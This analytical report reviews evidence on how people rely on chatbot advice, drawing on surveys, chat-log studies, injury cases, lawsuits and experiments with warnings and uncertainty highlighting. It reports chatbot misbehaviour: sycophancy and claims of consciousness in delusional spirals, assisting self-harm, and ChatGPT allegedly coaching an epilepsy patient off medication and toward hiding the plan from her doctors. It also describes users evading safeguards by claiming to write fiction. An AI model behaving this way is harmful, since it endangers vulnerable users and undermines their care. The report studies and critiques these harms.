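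By these figures, about 12% of all US adults (42% of 29%) asked AI about their physical health and then did not see anyone about it. Among adults under 30, the share was 21%. These shares do not measure how many people relied on the chatbot's answer, right or wrong. Some people may have asked about a cold that gave them no reason to see a doctor, and others may have acted on the chatbot's advice before seeing one.

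West Health and Gallup asked people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days whether what it told them had led them to skip a healthcare visit they would otherwise have made (*Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*), and 14% said it had. This is direct, though self-reported, evidence that chatbots change what people do about their health.

The press release reports the result less carefully. It says that 14% is about 14 million Americans, but 14% of the 66 million health users it reports is about 9 million, and it doesn't explain the difference. It also says that 84% of recent users "still saw a healthcare provider". That figure seems to be the share who answered no, which would include everyone who had no visit to skip.

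In West Health's survey, 33% of people who had used AI for health information trusted its accuracy (only 4% strongly), 34% distrusted it, and a third chose "neither trust nor distrust". People who distrust the information may still follow it. Stated trust also depends on how pollsters ask. In KFF's survey, 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it a great deal or a fair amount. The share of West Health's respondents who chose the neutral answer may explain much of the gap.

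### Five million harmed Britons

In July 2026 the polling company Opinium surveyed 2,000 UK adults online for Uswitch, a price-comparison service. Uswitch announced that wrong advice from chatbots had harmed more than five million Britons. The figure comes from the 837 people in the sample who had turned to AI for advice. Opinium asked them whether a chatbot had ever given them advice that "turned out to be wrong and caused a real problem". About 190 people (23%) said yes, 64% said no and 13% weren't sure. Uswitch then scaled the result up:

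23% of advice users ≈ 9.8% of all UK adults ≈ 5.4 million of 55 million people

The arithmetic is correct, but "harmed" is Uswitch's word. The question let respondents decide what counted as a real problem, and it covered everything they had ever asked. Travel was one of the most common subjects, so a wrong museum opening time could count. The most frequent problem was embarrassment or upset (30%), followed by a financial loss (25%), a health scare (24%) and a damaged relationship (21%). These shares add up to exactly 100%, which suggests that people had to choose one of the four, with no "other" option. The 1.3 million Britons said to have lost money correspond to about 48 respondents, and the published results don't include the amounts they lost.

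Opinium asked UK adults whether they had ever acted on a chatbot's personal advice "without checking it with anyone else first", and 18% said yes. Uswitch announced that these people had made a personal decision on a chatbot's word alone. But someone who looked up the advice on the National Health Service's website without talking to anybody could truthfully say yes, as could someone who followed a good suggestion about what to wear to an interview. The result shows that acting without consulting another person is common, especially among people aged 18 to 29 (40%), but not that people rarely check.

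A company that wants press coverage has a reason to describe its results in the most alarming way. The answers may still be true, and the number of people harmed could be higher, because a survey counts only the harm that people notice and blame on the chatbot. A nurse who gave a child the wrong dose might blame the illness for the child's decline and answer no. The 13% who weren't sure may include people in a similar position.

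West Health's survey has a similar gap because it misses unsafe advice that seemed sensible to users. In it, 11% of recent users said AI had given them health advice they believed was unsafe. People who recognised the danger were presumably less likely to follow the advice, so this figure mostly counts errors that someone caught.

### When users hand over their judgment

Chat logs don't depend on people's memory. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic when the paper came out. To protect privacy, the team had language models read and summarise the conversations. One model first discarded conversations that had little bearing on the study, such as purely technical work, or in which the user showed malicious intent. A stronger model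 then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on three dangers.

The team calls the first danger reality distortion, in which Claude could leave someone with a false belief, for example by agreeing that their relatives are spying on them. In value judgment distortion, the user lets Claude make moral judgments, such as whether a partner is "toxic". In action distortion, the user hands over personal decisions to Claude, for instance by asking for a break-up message and sending it word for word.

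Reality distortion was the most common severe rating, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two severe ratings each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. If moderate cases are included, at least one of the dangers was present in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

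These ratings describe a risk, and many of the users may have come to no harm. Someone who sends a message that Claude wrote may be happy with it. The team also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 of the 1.5 million, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief or acted on one. In another 0.018% (about 270), users had typically sent a message that Claude had drafted or coached and then regretted it. One summary quotes users saying "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Other users had ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions because of beliefs that Claude had endorsed.

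This is among the little evidence from ordinary use that links particular answers to later actions, but it covers only users who came back to the same conversation and mentioned what they had done. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their figures are probably a minimum. The figures are a minimum only if the model wrongly flagged few conversations, which is hard to guarantee for something that happens once in 2,000 conversations. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human rating, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would fail it only on the severe ones.

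The team also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations rated moderate or severe for any of the three dangers got a larger share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but those in which users had acted against their own values got a much smaller share. People evidently notice when they regret a message but mistake a false belief for an insight, so surveys of satisfaction or harm probably miss many false beliefs.

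### Users in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the share of users active in a given week whose conversations showed each of three warning signs of distress. It doesn't convert these shares into numbers of people, so the last column below does so using the figure of 800 million users that OpenAI gave three months later.

| Warning sign | Share of weekly users | Out of 800 million |
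|---|---|---|
| **Possible suicidal planning or intent** | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| **Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT** | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| **Possible psychosis or mania** | 0.07% | 560,000 |

The same person can appear in more than one row. OpenAI calls these initial estimates and warns that a system for finding rare events will flag some people wrongly. If the system wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the users who had no suicidal thoughts, those mistakes would make up 0.1% of all users, or two thirds of the reported 0.15%. The system will also miss people who express such thoughts indirectly.

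Even exact figures would measure users' distress, not harm caused by a chatbot. Many of these people were presumably in crisis before they opened ChatGPT, and OpenAI trains its models to direct them to helplines. The company estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65% in ordinary use, but it gives no starting rate, so readers can't tell what share of replies is still unsatisfactory. The clinicians who judged the replies agreed only 71 to 77% of the time.

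### Delusional spirals

Company figures show how many users may be in trouble but very little of what the chatbot told them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on complete conversations from 19 people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. In a delusional spiral, a user and a chatbot build up a false belief together, often over thousands of messages. Some of the 19 believed they had discovered faster-than-light travel, and others believed the chatbot had become conscious.

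Participants joined through a public call or a support group for people with such experiences. The logs contained 391,562 messages, most of them with GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 labels for what users and chatbots said, and used a Gemini model to apply them. On a sample of 560 messages, its labels matched the researchers' majority view 77.9% of the time.

Sycophancy appeared in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. In 37.5% of them the chatbot told the user that they or their ideas had great significance, and in 21.2% it presented itself as having feelings or consciousness. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations went on more than twice as long as they otherwise did. The romance may not have prolonged them, since people who are already attached to a chatbot may both say so and stay longer.

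The researchers read every message that the model had labelled as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal messages but only 82 of 133 violent ones, which shows how many false alarms automatic labelling can produce. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how often chatbots encouraged violent thoughts, 33% in one place and 17% in another.

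These percentages don't apply to ordinary users, because the researchers looked for people who had come to harm and left out logs that showed no delusions. Their study shows what a chatbot can say to someone in a delusional spiral, but not how many people enter one or whether the chatbot started it. It has better evidence than the company studies of what happened afterwards. One participant died by suicide, and others damaged their careers and relationships. Journalists had confirmed the events behind some of the logs, but the researchers had no medical diagnoses.

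The problem extends beyond GPT-4o. *DelusionEval* (2026) gave current models conversation histories from 18 affected users and found that the models still behaved in many of the same ways. No users took part, so the test measures only what the chatbots say.

### The arithmetic of scale

A very low rate of harm can still affect many people when hundreds of millions ask. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the people who ask ChatGPT about health each week received harmful advice and followed it:

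300,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 30,000 people a week

Nobody has measured the rate, so this is only an illustration. If one in a million acted on harmful advice, that would be 300 people a week. Going by the UK advice trial, one to seven people in 1,000 might do so, which would be 300,000 to 2.1 million. But participants in that trial discussed personal problems at length, while many of the 300 million may only ask a quick question about a vitamin. Fewer people would be injured than would follow the advice, since much bad advice does no lasting damage.

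Ordinary polls can't show which rate is right. Gallup surveyed 5,660 people for West Health. Even if all of them had asked a chatbot about health that week, a rate of one in 10,000 would mean that fewer than one person in the sample had followed harmful advice. A few people who misread the question would outnumber the real cases. Chat logs are large enough to contain thousands of cases, but they usually end before the user acts on the advice, such as by taking a pill or canceling an appointment.

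The same calculation can be done for benefits. If one in 1,000 of the weekly askers saw a doctor sooner because they learned that a symptom was serious, that would be 300,000 people a week, but nobody has measured this rate either.

### Benefits and the missing comparison

Most people who ask chatbots about health are pleased with the answers. In Pew's June survey, 47% of them called the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful and 5% unhelpful. KFF found that 92% of people who had asked about physical health were satisfied, though only 19% were very satisfied. As the ratings of Claude show, approval is weak evidence that an answer benefited the user.

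Almost half (46%) of West Health's respondents said AI had made them more confident in talking to a health provider, 22% said it had helped them identify a problem earlier, and 19% said it had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures. Twice as many people reported identifying a problem earlier as reported receiving unsafe advice. But these reports are no more reliable than the reports of harm. Some of the problems may have been false alarms, and patients can rarely know whether a test they never had was unnecessary.

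Surveys and logs don't show what would have happened without the chatbot. In KFF's poll, 19% of people who had used AI for health said a major reason was that they couldn't afford to see a provider, and 18% cited having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment. Without AI, they might have used a search engine, asked a relative or done nothing. In Bean and colleagues' trial, which used older models and invented patients, people who used their normal sources did at least as well as people who used a chatbot.

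Gallup's question about skipped visits covers what people would otherwise have done, but the answers can't separate harm from benefit. Someone who stayed home with indigestion and saved the cost of an appointment would answer yes. So would someone who stayed home with the first signs of a heart attack, if they survived. The survey can't include anyone who died.

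## Injuries, deaths and court cases

Doctors and lawyers can fill some gaps in surveys and chat logs because they start with an injury and work back to a conversation. Their accounts differ in reliability because doctors publish case reports to alert colleagues to something unusual, while lawyers write complaints to win. A complaint contains only allegations until a court has weighed the evidence. Blaming a chatbot's answer for an injury requires evidence that the chatbot gave that answer, that the person acted on it, and that the action caused the injury.

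### Bromide in place of salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who went to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no history of mental illness. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital detained him for psychiatric treatment. He had bromism, or bromide poisoning, which was fairly common in the early twentieth century, when many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide.

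As he recovered, the man said he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride). He had studied nutrition at college and decided to remove chloride from his diet as an experiment. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the top of the normal range. He spent three weeks in hospital and was well at a check-up two weeks later.

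The blood test leaves little doubt that he had taken bromide and that it had poisoned him. The doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT, so what it told him is much less certain. He said he had read there that bromide could replace chloride, and the doctors suspect that the answer was about other uses, such as cleaning. When they asked an old version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

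If the man received a similar answer, it may have been correct for cleaning products and dangerous only to someone planning to eat the substitute. He may also have ignored a warning, or asked his question without indicating that he meant food. The case shows how a chatbot can contribute to a poisoning, but it is unclear how much of the mistake was the chatbot's.

### A night on Mount Shasta

In 2026 three hikers used Google's chatbot Gemini to plan a climb of Mount Shasta, a volcano in northern California. They had planned an eight-hour ascent but didn't reach the summit until 7 pm. They tried to come down in the dark and spent the night in a canyon before rescuers reached them. The county sheriff said Gemini had advised them to take much less food and water than they needed. Financial Express, retelling a *Chicago Tribune* report, says it is unclear how far the chatbot was to blame.

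The account of Gemini's advice comes from the sheriff, not from the conversation itself. Even if it is accurate, a shortage of supplies explains only part of what happened. Hunger and thirst may have slowed the hikers, who also kept climbing into the evening. The sheriff's office later warned visitors not to rely solely on AI when planning a trip. Checking a guidebook or calling a ranger station would probably have taken little effort and corrected the packing list.

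### A plan to stop epilepsy medication

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle with severe epilepsy, died in February 2026 after coming off lamotrigine, the drug that was controlling her seizures. Her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October. Much of the public information comes from the *New York Times*, whose reporters reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT, according to Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o's alleged role in woman's death* (2026).

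Amazon had told Wan in November 2025 that she would lose her job, and she needed a new one by mid-February to stay in the United States. She feared that lamotrigine was slowing her thinking and speech. Hindustan Times' *Woman dies after ChatGPT allegedly advised her to reduce epilepsy medication* recounts that she asked ChatGPT in January about taking a lower dose, and it called the idea reasonable and achievable. It also advised her to see a doctor, but within hours it praised her for no longer relying on a doctor's prescription. Its schedules took her from her full dose to nothing in about 25 days. Her parents allege that it also encouraged her to hide the plan from her doctors and praised her for refusing a blood test that could have exposed it.

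Wan voiced worry about the plan throughout, on at least 158 occasions according to a *New York Times* count. ChatGPT sometimes told her to talk to a medical professional, but it often reassured her. When she wrote that she felt a little scared, it answered that she had "absolutely no need to worry". It said her confusion and lost time were signs that her brain was adjusting.

Wan relied on the advice without completely trusting it. She raised a worry 158 times but kept following the plan. She was checking it in a sense, but with the chatbot that had given it to her. A second source might have stopped her, as her neurologist told the *New York Times* that he wouldn't have considered lowering the dose for a patient like her. The confusion she described may also have weakened the judgment she needed to abandon the plan.

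The evidence that ChatGPT gave this advice and that Wan followed it is strong. Besides the messages, City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports that, according to the complaint, a test after her death found lamotrigine at about a fifth of the lowest usual therapeutic level. It is harder to connect her death to the chatbot. The medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which can also kill people who take their medicine as prescribed. Stopping a drug that prevents seizures plausibly raised her risk, but the medical findings alone don't establish that ChatGPT caused her death, as IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* notes.

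Her parents' lawyers argue that OpenAI knew how to prevent such advice. OpenAI's public rules for its models forbid reproducing copyrighted text even if a user insists, but treat the guidance on regulated medical advice as less binding. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes this as the novel part of the case. The comparison suggests that a firmer rule was possible. A ban on all prescription guidance would stop a nurse from using the chatbot to check a dose, but a narrower ban on writing schedules for stopping a prescribed drug without a doctor would block far fewer useful answers.

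OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it involved an older model, GPT-4o, which the company removed from the consumer version of ChatGPT on 13 February, a day after the estimated date of death. OpenAI says newer models are better at recognising when someone may need urgent attention. By late October it had not answered the complaint in court.

In two other lawsuits, the plaintiffs are users who survived. Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a life-threatening blood clot in his lungs, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. David Rosenthal, from Washington State, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications and doses and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice,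 leading to mental health crisis* reports that he was in hospital with mental health problems soon after he began consulting ChatGPT.

### Adam Raine and the disputed safeguards

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old student from California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and later talked to it about his distress and suicidal thoughts. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, drew him away from his family and gave him information he used to end his life.

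OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. It says he got past the safeguards by presenting his questions as fiction, and it attributes the harm at least partly to his "misuse" of the product. Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, also reports the company's claims that he told ChatGPT he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11 and that people around him had ignored his appeals for help. OpenAI says the family quoted selectively from his conversations. It has given the court fuller logs, but they are sealed, so outsiders can't judge whether the missing context matters.

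The family says ChatGPT had few safeguards to bypass. The *First Amended Complaint* by the family's lawyers, Edelson PC, says ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed" and alleges that OpenAI loosened its rules twice. Early versions refused outright to discuss self-harm, but in May 2024 the company allegedly told the model to give users space to feel heard and not to end the conversation. In February 2025, OpenAI allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of forbidden content and told the model to take extra care instead.

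The lawyers say that Raine's use then grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, and that messages about self-harm increased tenfold. The timing fits their theory, but his crisis could also have been deepening for other reasons. There was also an argument for changing the old rule, since a flat refusal can leave someone in distress with nobody to talk to. The dispute is partly about whether OpenAI replaced that refusal with something safer.

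### Why the person who gets round a safeguard may still need it

A chatbot's rule against explaining how to build a weapon protects other people from the user, while a rule against giving information about suicide mainly protects the user. Someone who wants to die has a strong reason to get round the suicide rule, and doing so doesn't make them any less vulnerable.

A claim to be writing fiction is persuasive because it is often true. A novelist and a teenager in crisis could send the same message, and a model couldn't tell them apart from that message alone. But Raine's parents allege in their complaint that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm and that ChatGPT's memory had recorded that he was 16 (Hendrix, 2025, *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*). According to the complaint, fewer than half of the flags had a confidence score above 50%, but 23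 scored above 90%. If these allegations are right, a claim to be writing fiction should have counted for very little.

A developer could reasonably object to a demand for perfect safeguards by arguing that no safeguard stops every determined user, and that liability for every successful deception would push it to refuse requests from novelists, nurses and researchers as well. This argument is weaker when the developer already has strong signs that a particular user is in danger.

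In California, misuse is a complete defence to a product liability claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI says Raine broke its terms, which forbid users to ask for advice about suicide or self-harm. But OpenAI evidently foresaw that some users would ask, since it wrote a rule against it. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, says Raine used ChatGPT in the very way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

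### Malicious commands in shared conversations

People can also trust a chatbot's answer to somebody else's question. In December 2025 the security company Huntress reported an attack on Mac users who had searched the web for help with freeing up disk space. The search results included conversations that strangers had published through the sharing features of ChatGPT and Grok, xAI's chatbot. The conversations looked like ordinary technical help, but one of the steps was to copy a command into the computer, which installed software that steals passwords and other data.

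The attackers relied on the chatbots' reputation and didn't need to break into the victims' computers or chatbot accounts. The pages were on the chatbot companies' own websites, so the common advice to check a web address would not have exposed the fraud. The victims also had to run a command they presumably didn't understand. Many people do this with honest instructions too, because technical help is meant to spare them from learning how the system works.

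### Causes, coincidences and missing totals

A single well-documented case can prove that a kind of harm is possible. The bromide report, for example, shows that a person can take a poison after a chat with a chatbot. But cases can't show how common such injuries are, because they become public only when a doctor finds them interesting, a journalist hears of them or a lawyer thinks they can be won. Dividing the number of lawsuits by the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT wouldn't give a meaningful injury rate, since most injured people never sue and some of those who do may be wrong about the cause.

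Other risks in a person's life make the cause harder to establish. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. His estate alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him and convinced him that she was trying to kill him. The estate also says in its complaint that he had been through a divorce and struggled with alcohol, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Records of the conversations cannot show whether he would have become delusional without a chatbot, or whether he would have recovered if it had challenged him.

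Doctors also find it hard to tell whether a chatbot caused a patient's illness. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a patient who developed psychosis for the first time while using a chatbot. They say it remains unclear how often such reports reflect new illness rather than existing illness that got worse. Someone who is becoming psychotic may also start using a chatbot more, in which case heavy use would be an early symptom rather than a cause.

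The bromide case avoids most of this difficulty because bromide leaves a chemical trace and the man improved once he stopped taking it, but the conversation is missing. In Wan's case the conversation has survived, but epilepsy could have killed her anyway. A case with both a complete conversation log and an injury with only one plausible cause would be much stronger evidence than either.

A user's earlier problems don't automatically clear a company in court. Under California law, a defendant can be liable if its conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, even if other causes contributed. A jury can therefore accept that Raine had suicidal thoughts years before he used ChatGPT and still find that ChatGPT made a decisive difference. The jury has to reach its conclusion about one person, without the comparison a researcher would want between many similar people with and without a chatbot.

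### When courts find reliance reasonable

Some legal claims succeed only if the misled person reasonably relied on what they read. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement discounts. It wrongly said he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the discount afterwards. Air Canada refused the refund and pointed out that another page on its website had the correct rule. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found his reliance reasonable because customers shouldn't have to check one part of a company's website against another. It ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

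In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a court in Georgia rejected Mark Walters's defamation claim against OpenAI. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the suit accused Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money. Riehl had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, soon established that the claim was false and never published it. The court ruled for OpenAI partly because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact, and Riehl had not. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he was entitled to damages.

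The two decisions are compatible. Air Canada's chatbot was answering for the airline about the airline's own rules, so a customer could expect it to be right. Riehl was using a general-purpose program and had access to the original document. *Walters* therefore gives little guidance on a reader who does believe a false answer and has no document to check it against. Most people who ask about their health have no such document. *Moffatt* concerned a modest sum, and other courts don't have to follow it.

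Later rulings on chatbots and deaths have mostly decided whether a case may go ahead. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the suicide of a 14-year-old, to proceed, but the parties settled before the court ruled on the merits. In April 2026 a federal judge let the suit by Soelberg's estate continue alongside a separate state suit on behalf of his mother's estate. Neither ruling decided whether it was reasonable for a user to believe a chatbot.

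### Product or service

Most of the families accuse OpenAI of selling a defective product. Under that claim, they may not have to prove that the company was careless, only that the design was defective and caused the harm. The court would ask whether OpenAI could foresee that people would rely on ChatGPT's answers or become attached to it, and whether a safer design would have protected them.

OpenAI says that ChatGPT is a service and so isn't subject to the strict rules for products. *Garcia* has not settled whether a chatbot is a product. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says that the judge treated the chatbot as a product because the complaint was about specific design features. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, says the question remained open. They may differ because the ruling came early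 in the case and let the claims proceed without finally deciding them.

In many of these suits, the families mainly object that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or suicidal thoughts, and factual errors matter little. They blame its flattery, its memory for personal details and its human-like manner. Laboratory experiments have shown that flattery can make people more certain that they are right, but the experiments were brief and none involved people in crisis. The families therefore have to show what months of such conversations did to a particular person.

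Courts may also refuse to compensate harm that isn't physical. Mondaq describes a recent gambling case in which a federal court dismissed addiction claims because product liability in New York requires a physical injury. Under that rule, someone who lost a job or a marriage after a chatbot drew them into a delusion could have no product liability claim unless they were also physically injured.

### "Sole source of truth"

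In its terms of use, OpenAI tells people not to rely on ChatGPT's output as a sole source of truth or factual information. The company cites this clause against the Raine family. When a reporter asked about the bromide case, OpenAI pointed to its terms, which also say its services aren't meant for diagnosing or treating any health condition, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*.

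The clause makes some sense for ordinary errors. The Mount Shasta hikers would probably have been better off following similar advice. A court could also decide that a user who ignored a clear warning was partly to blame, though few people read terms of use.

The clause seems irrelevant to Raine's case, because his parents' main complaint isn't that he believed a false statement. Checking information against a second source doesn't protect someone whom accurate information would endanger. Raine was also a minor, and the law generally lets minors withdraw from contracts. Suzanne Adams had no part in her son's conversations with ChatGPT, so it is hard to see how his agreement to its terms could limit a claim over her death.

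The terms are even weaker if the chatbot contradicts them. OpenAI advises users to consult other sources, but Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT presented her doctors as obstacles and told her what to keep from them. A user who has read a general warning once and specific reassurance many times will probably give the reassurance more weight. The warnings counted in *Walters* because Riehl had taken them seriously.

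Several US states accuse OpenAI of encouraging users to trust ChatGPT, although its terms disclaim that trust. Florida sued in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states, including Arizona, Iowa and Nebraska, filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states also say that it falsely presented ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable" and that users can easily get round some of its safeguards. Their examples of harm range from encouragement of suicide to bad tax advice.

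Such suits concern what a company told the public, so a state generally doesn't have to prove that a specific person believed it and was harmed, which is the hardest thing to prove in the families' cases. OpenAI could answer that a product can be reliable enough to be useful and still need checking, as a good reference book does. Whether that answer succeeds will depend on how strongly the company promoted ChatGPT's safety and how clearly it explained the limits.

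### Where the lawsuits stand

In February 2026 a judge in San Francisco granted a request to coordinate *Raine* with 11 other cases against OpenAI. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) also paused all 12 cases until a trial judge took over. OpenAI supported the request, while Raine's father and the bank acting for Adams's estate opposed it. Coordination lets one judge handle the cases' shared questions of evidence and law, and is not a ruling on who is right.

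By 1 December the group had grown to 33 cases before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest cases is about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. The number grew partly because a few legal organisations represent many of the families, so the increase doesn't show that ChatGPT became more dangerous during the year. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible. The court had not yet decided whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, and no court had ruled on the allegations about Wan's death.

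## Trials of warnings, checking tools and other remedies

Researchers have tried to make people more careful with a chatbot's answers by using on-screen reminders, marks on doubtful passages, enforced pauses, training and second opinions. Many of these remedies make people follow a chatbot less often, but this helps only if the answers they stop following are mostly wrong.

### Two numbers for every remedy

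A fair test of a remedy must measure both how much it lowers users' acceptance of wrong answers and how much it lowers their acceptance of right ones. If a chatbot gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and a warning lowers both acceptance rates by 20 percentage points, users will accept 20 fewer wrong answers and 180 fewer right ones.

| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answers accepted** | 720 of 900 (80%) | 540 of 900 (60%) |
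| **Wrong answers accepted** | 60 of 100 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| **Gap between the two rates** | 20 points | 20 points |

With the warning, users are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and they reject nine more right answers for every wrong one they avoid. The developer could still truthfully announce that the warning cut overreliance by a third. Rejecting that many right answers may be worthwhile for drug doses, if users who reject an answer then look it up in a reference book. The ratio gets worse as chatbots improve. If the chatbot were right 99% of the time, the same warning would lead users to reject 99 more right answers for each wrong one they avoided.

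A single score for appropriate reliance can hide overreliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI gave correct advice in 75% of cases. Splitting the advice into parts and adding explanations raised appropriate reliance from 61.8% to 66.9% of decisions. Someone who accepted all of the AI's advice, including every error, would have scored 75%.

### Disclaimers, highlighting and hints

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) measured both numbers in an experiment with 400 people. Each person answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam, and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw GPT-4o advice that the researchers had made good or bad, and answered again. One group saw only the advice. The others saw it with a disclaimer asking them to verify the information, with highlighting on words to which the model had assigned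 a low probability, or rewritten as a hint that argued for the answer without stating it.

The table shows how often people followed the advice on the LSAT questions when it differed from their first answer.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain advice** | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| **Disclaimer** | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| **Highlighting** | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
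| **Hint** | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

People followed wrong advice less often with each of the three remedies. They also followed right advice less often with highlighting and hints, though those decreases could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer reliably improved the researchers' overall measure, the ratio of right to wrong advice followed. This is surprising because the disclaimer was the simplest remedy, and the result may not hold up. The disclaimer didn't reliably improve the ratio in the bean task, and one success among a dozen overlapping comparisons could be luck.

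In the bean task, the hint left out the last step of the calculation. The share of people who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved towards unhelpful advice fell from 85% to 57%. These drops are close to the equal cut in the worked example. Many people apparently decided the sum wasn't worth doing.

Participants couldn't rely on their own confidence either. Across the LSAT groups, it rose more when they had wrongly followed or ignored the advice than when they had chosen well. Bo and colleagues also warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning they see all the time. Their experiment typically took less than ten minutes, so it can't show whether people still read a disclaimer after a month.

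### Marking the doubtful parts of an answer

Highlighting worked much better in an experiment where people could act on it. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) first asked 90 people to work out which of two cars had more cargo space relative to its length. Some used an ordinary search engine and others used an AI search tool built on GPT-3.5. The AI users took about half as long and did just as well on four easy comparisons. On the fifth, the model often mixed up the figures for cargo space with the seats up and with the seats down, and only 47% of the AI users chose correctly, compared with 93% of the search engine users.

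Of the 51 people with the AI tool, 27 received a wrong answer to that question. All 27 followed it, and none asked again. As a group, the AI users later rated their results as reliable as the search engine users rated theirs.

In the second experiment, all 120 participants used an AI search tool. For some, a figure appeared in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. On the hard comparison, accuracy was 26% without colours, 53% with red marks, and 58% when the tool also marked the more probable figures in green. Accuracy on the easy comparisons didn't detectably change, so people were catching errors without rejecting correct answers. The colours also led people to check more on the hard task. Among those who asked for a whole comparison in one go, 15 of 31 asked a meaningful follow-up question on the hard task, compared with 5 of 24 on an easy one. Without colours, 2 of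 19 did so on each task.

The conditions were unusually favourable, though. Spatharioti and colleagues chose a hard question on which the model assigned low probabilities to its errors. They also gave the model the correct figures for later queries, so asking again fixed the mistake. An ordinary chatbot may assign a high probability to its error and may repeat it when asked again.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested the effects of uncertainty estimates that had not been selected for quality. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web.

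| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 83% | 52% |
| **The whole answer** | 77% | 55% |
| **Each step of the reasoning** | 82% | 52% |
| **Each word** | 89% | 57% |

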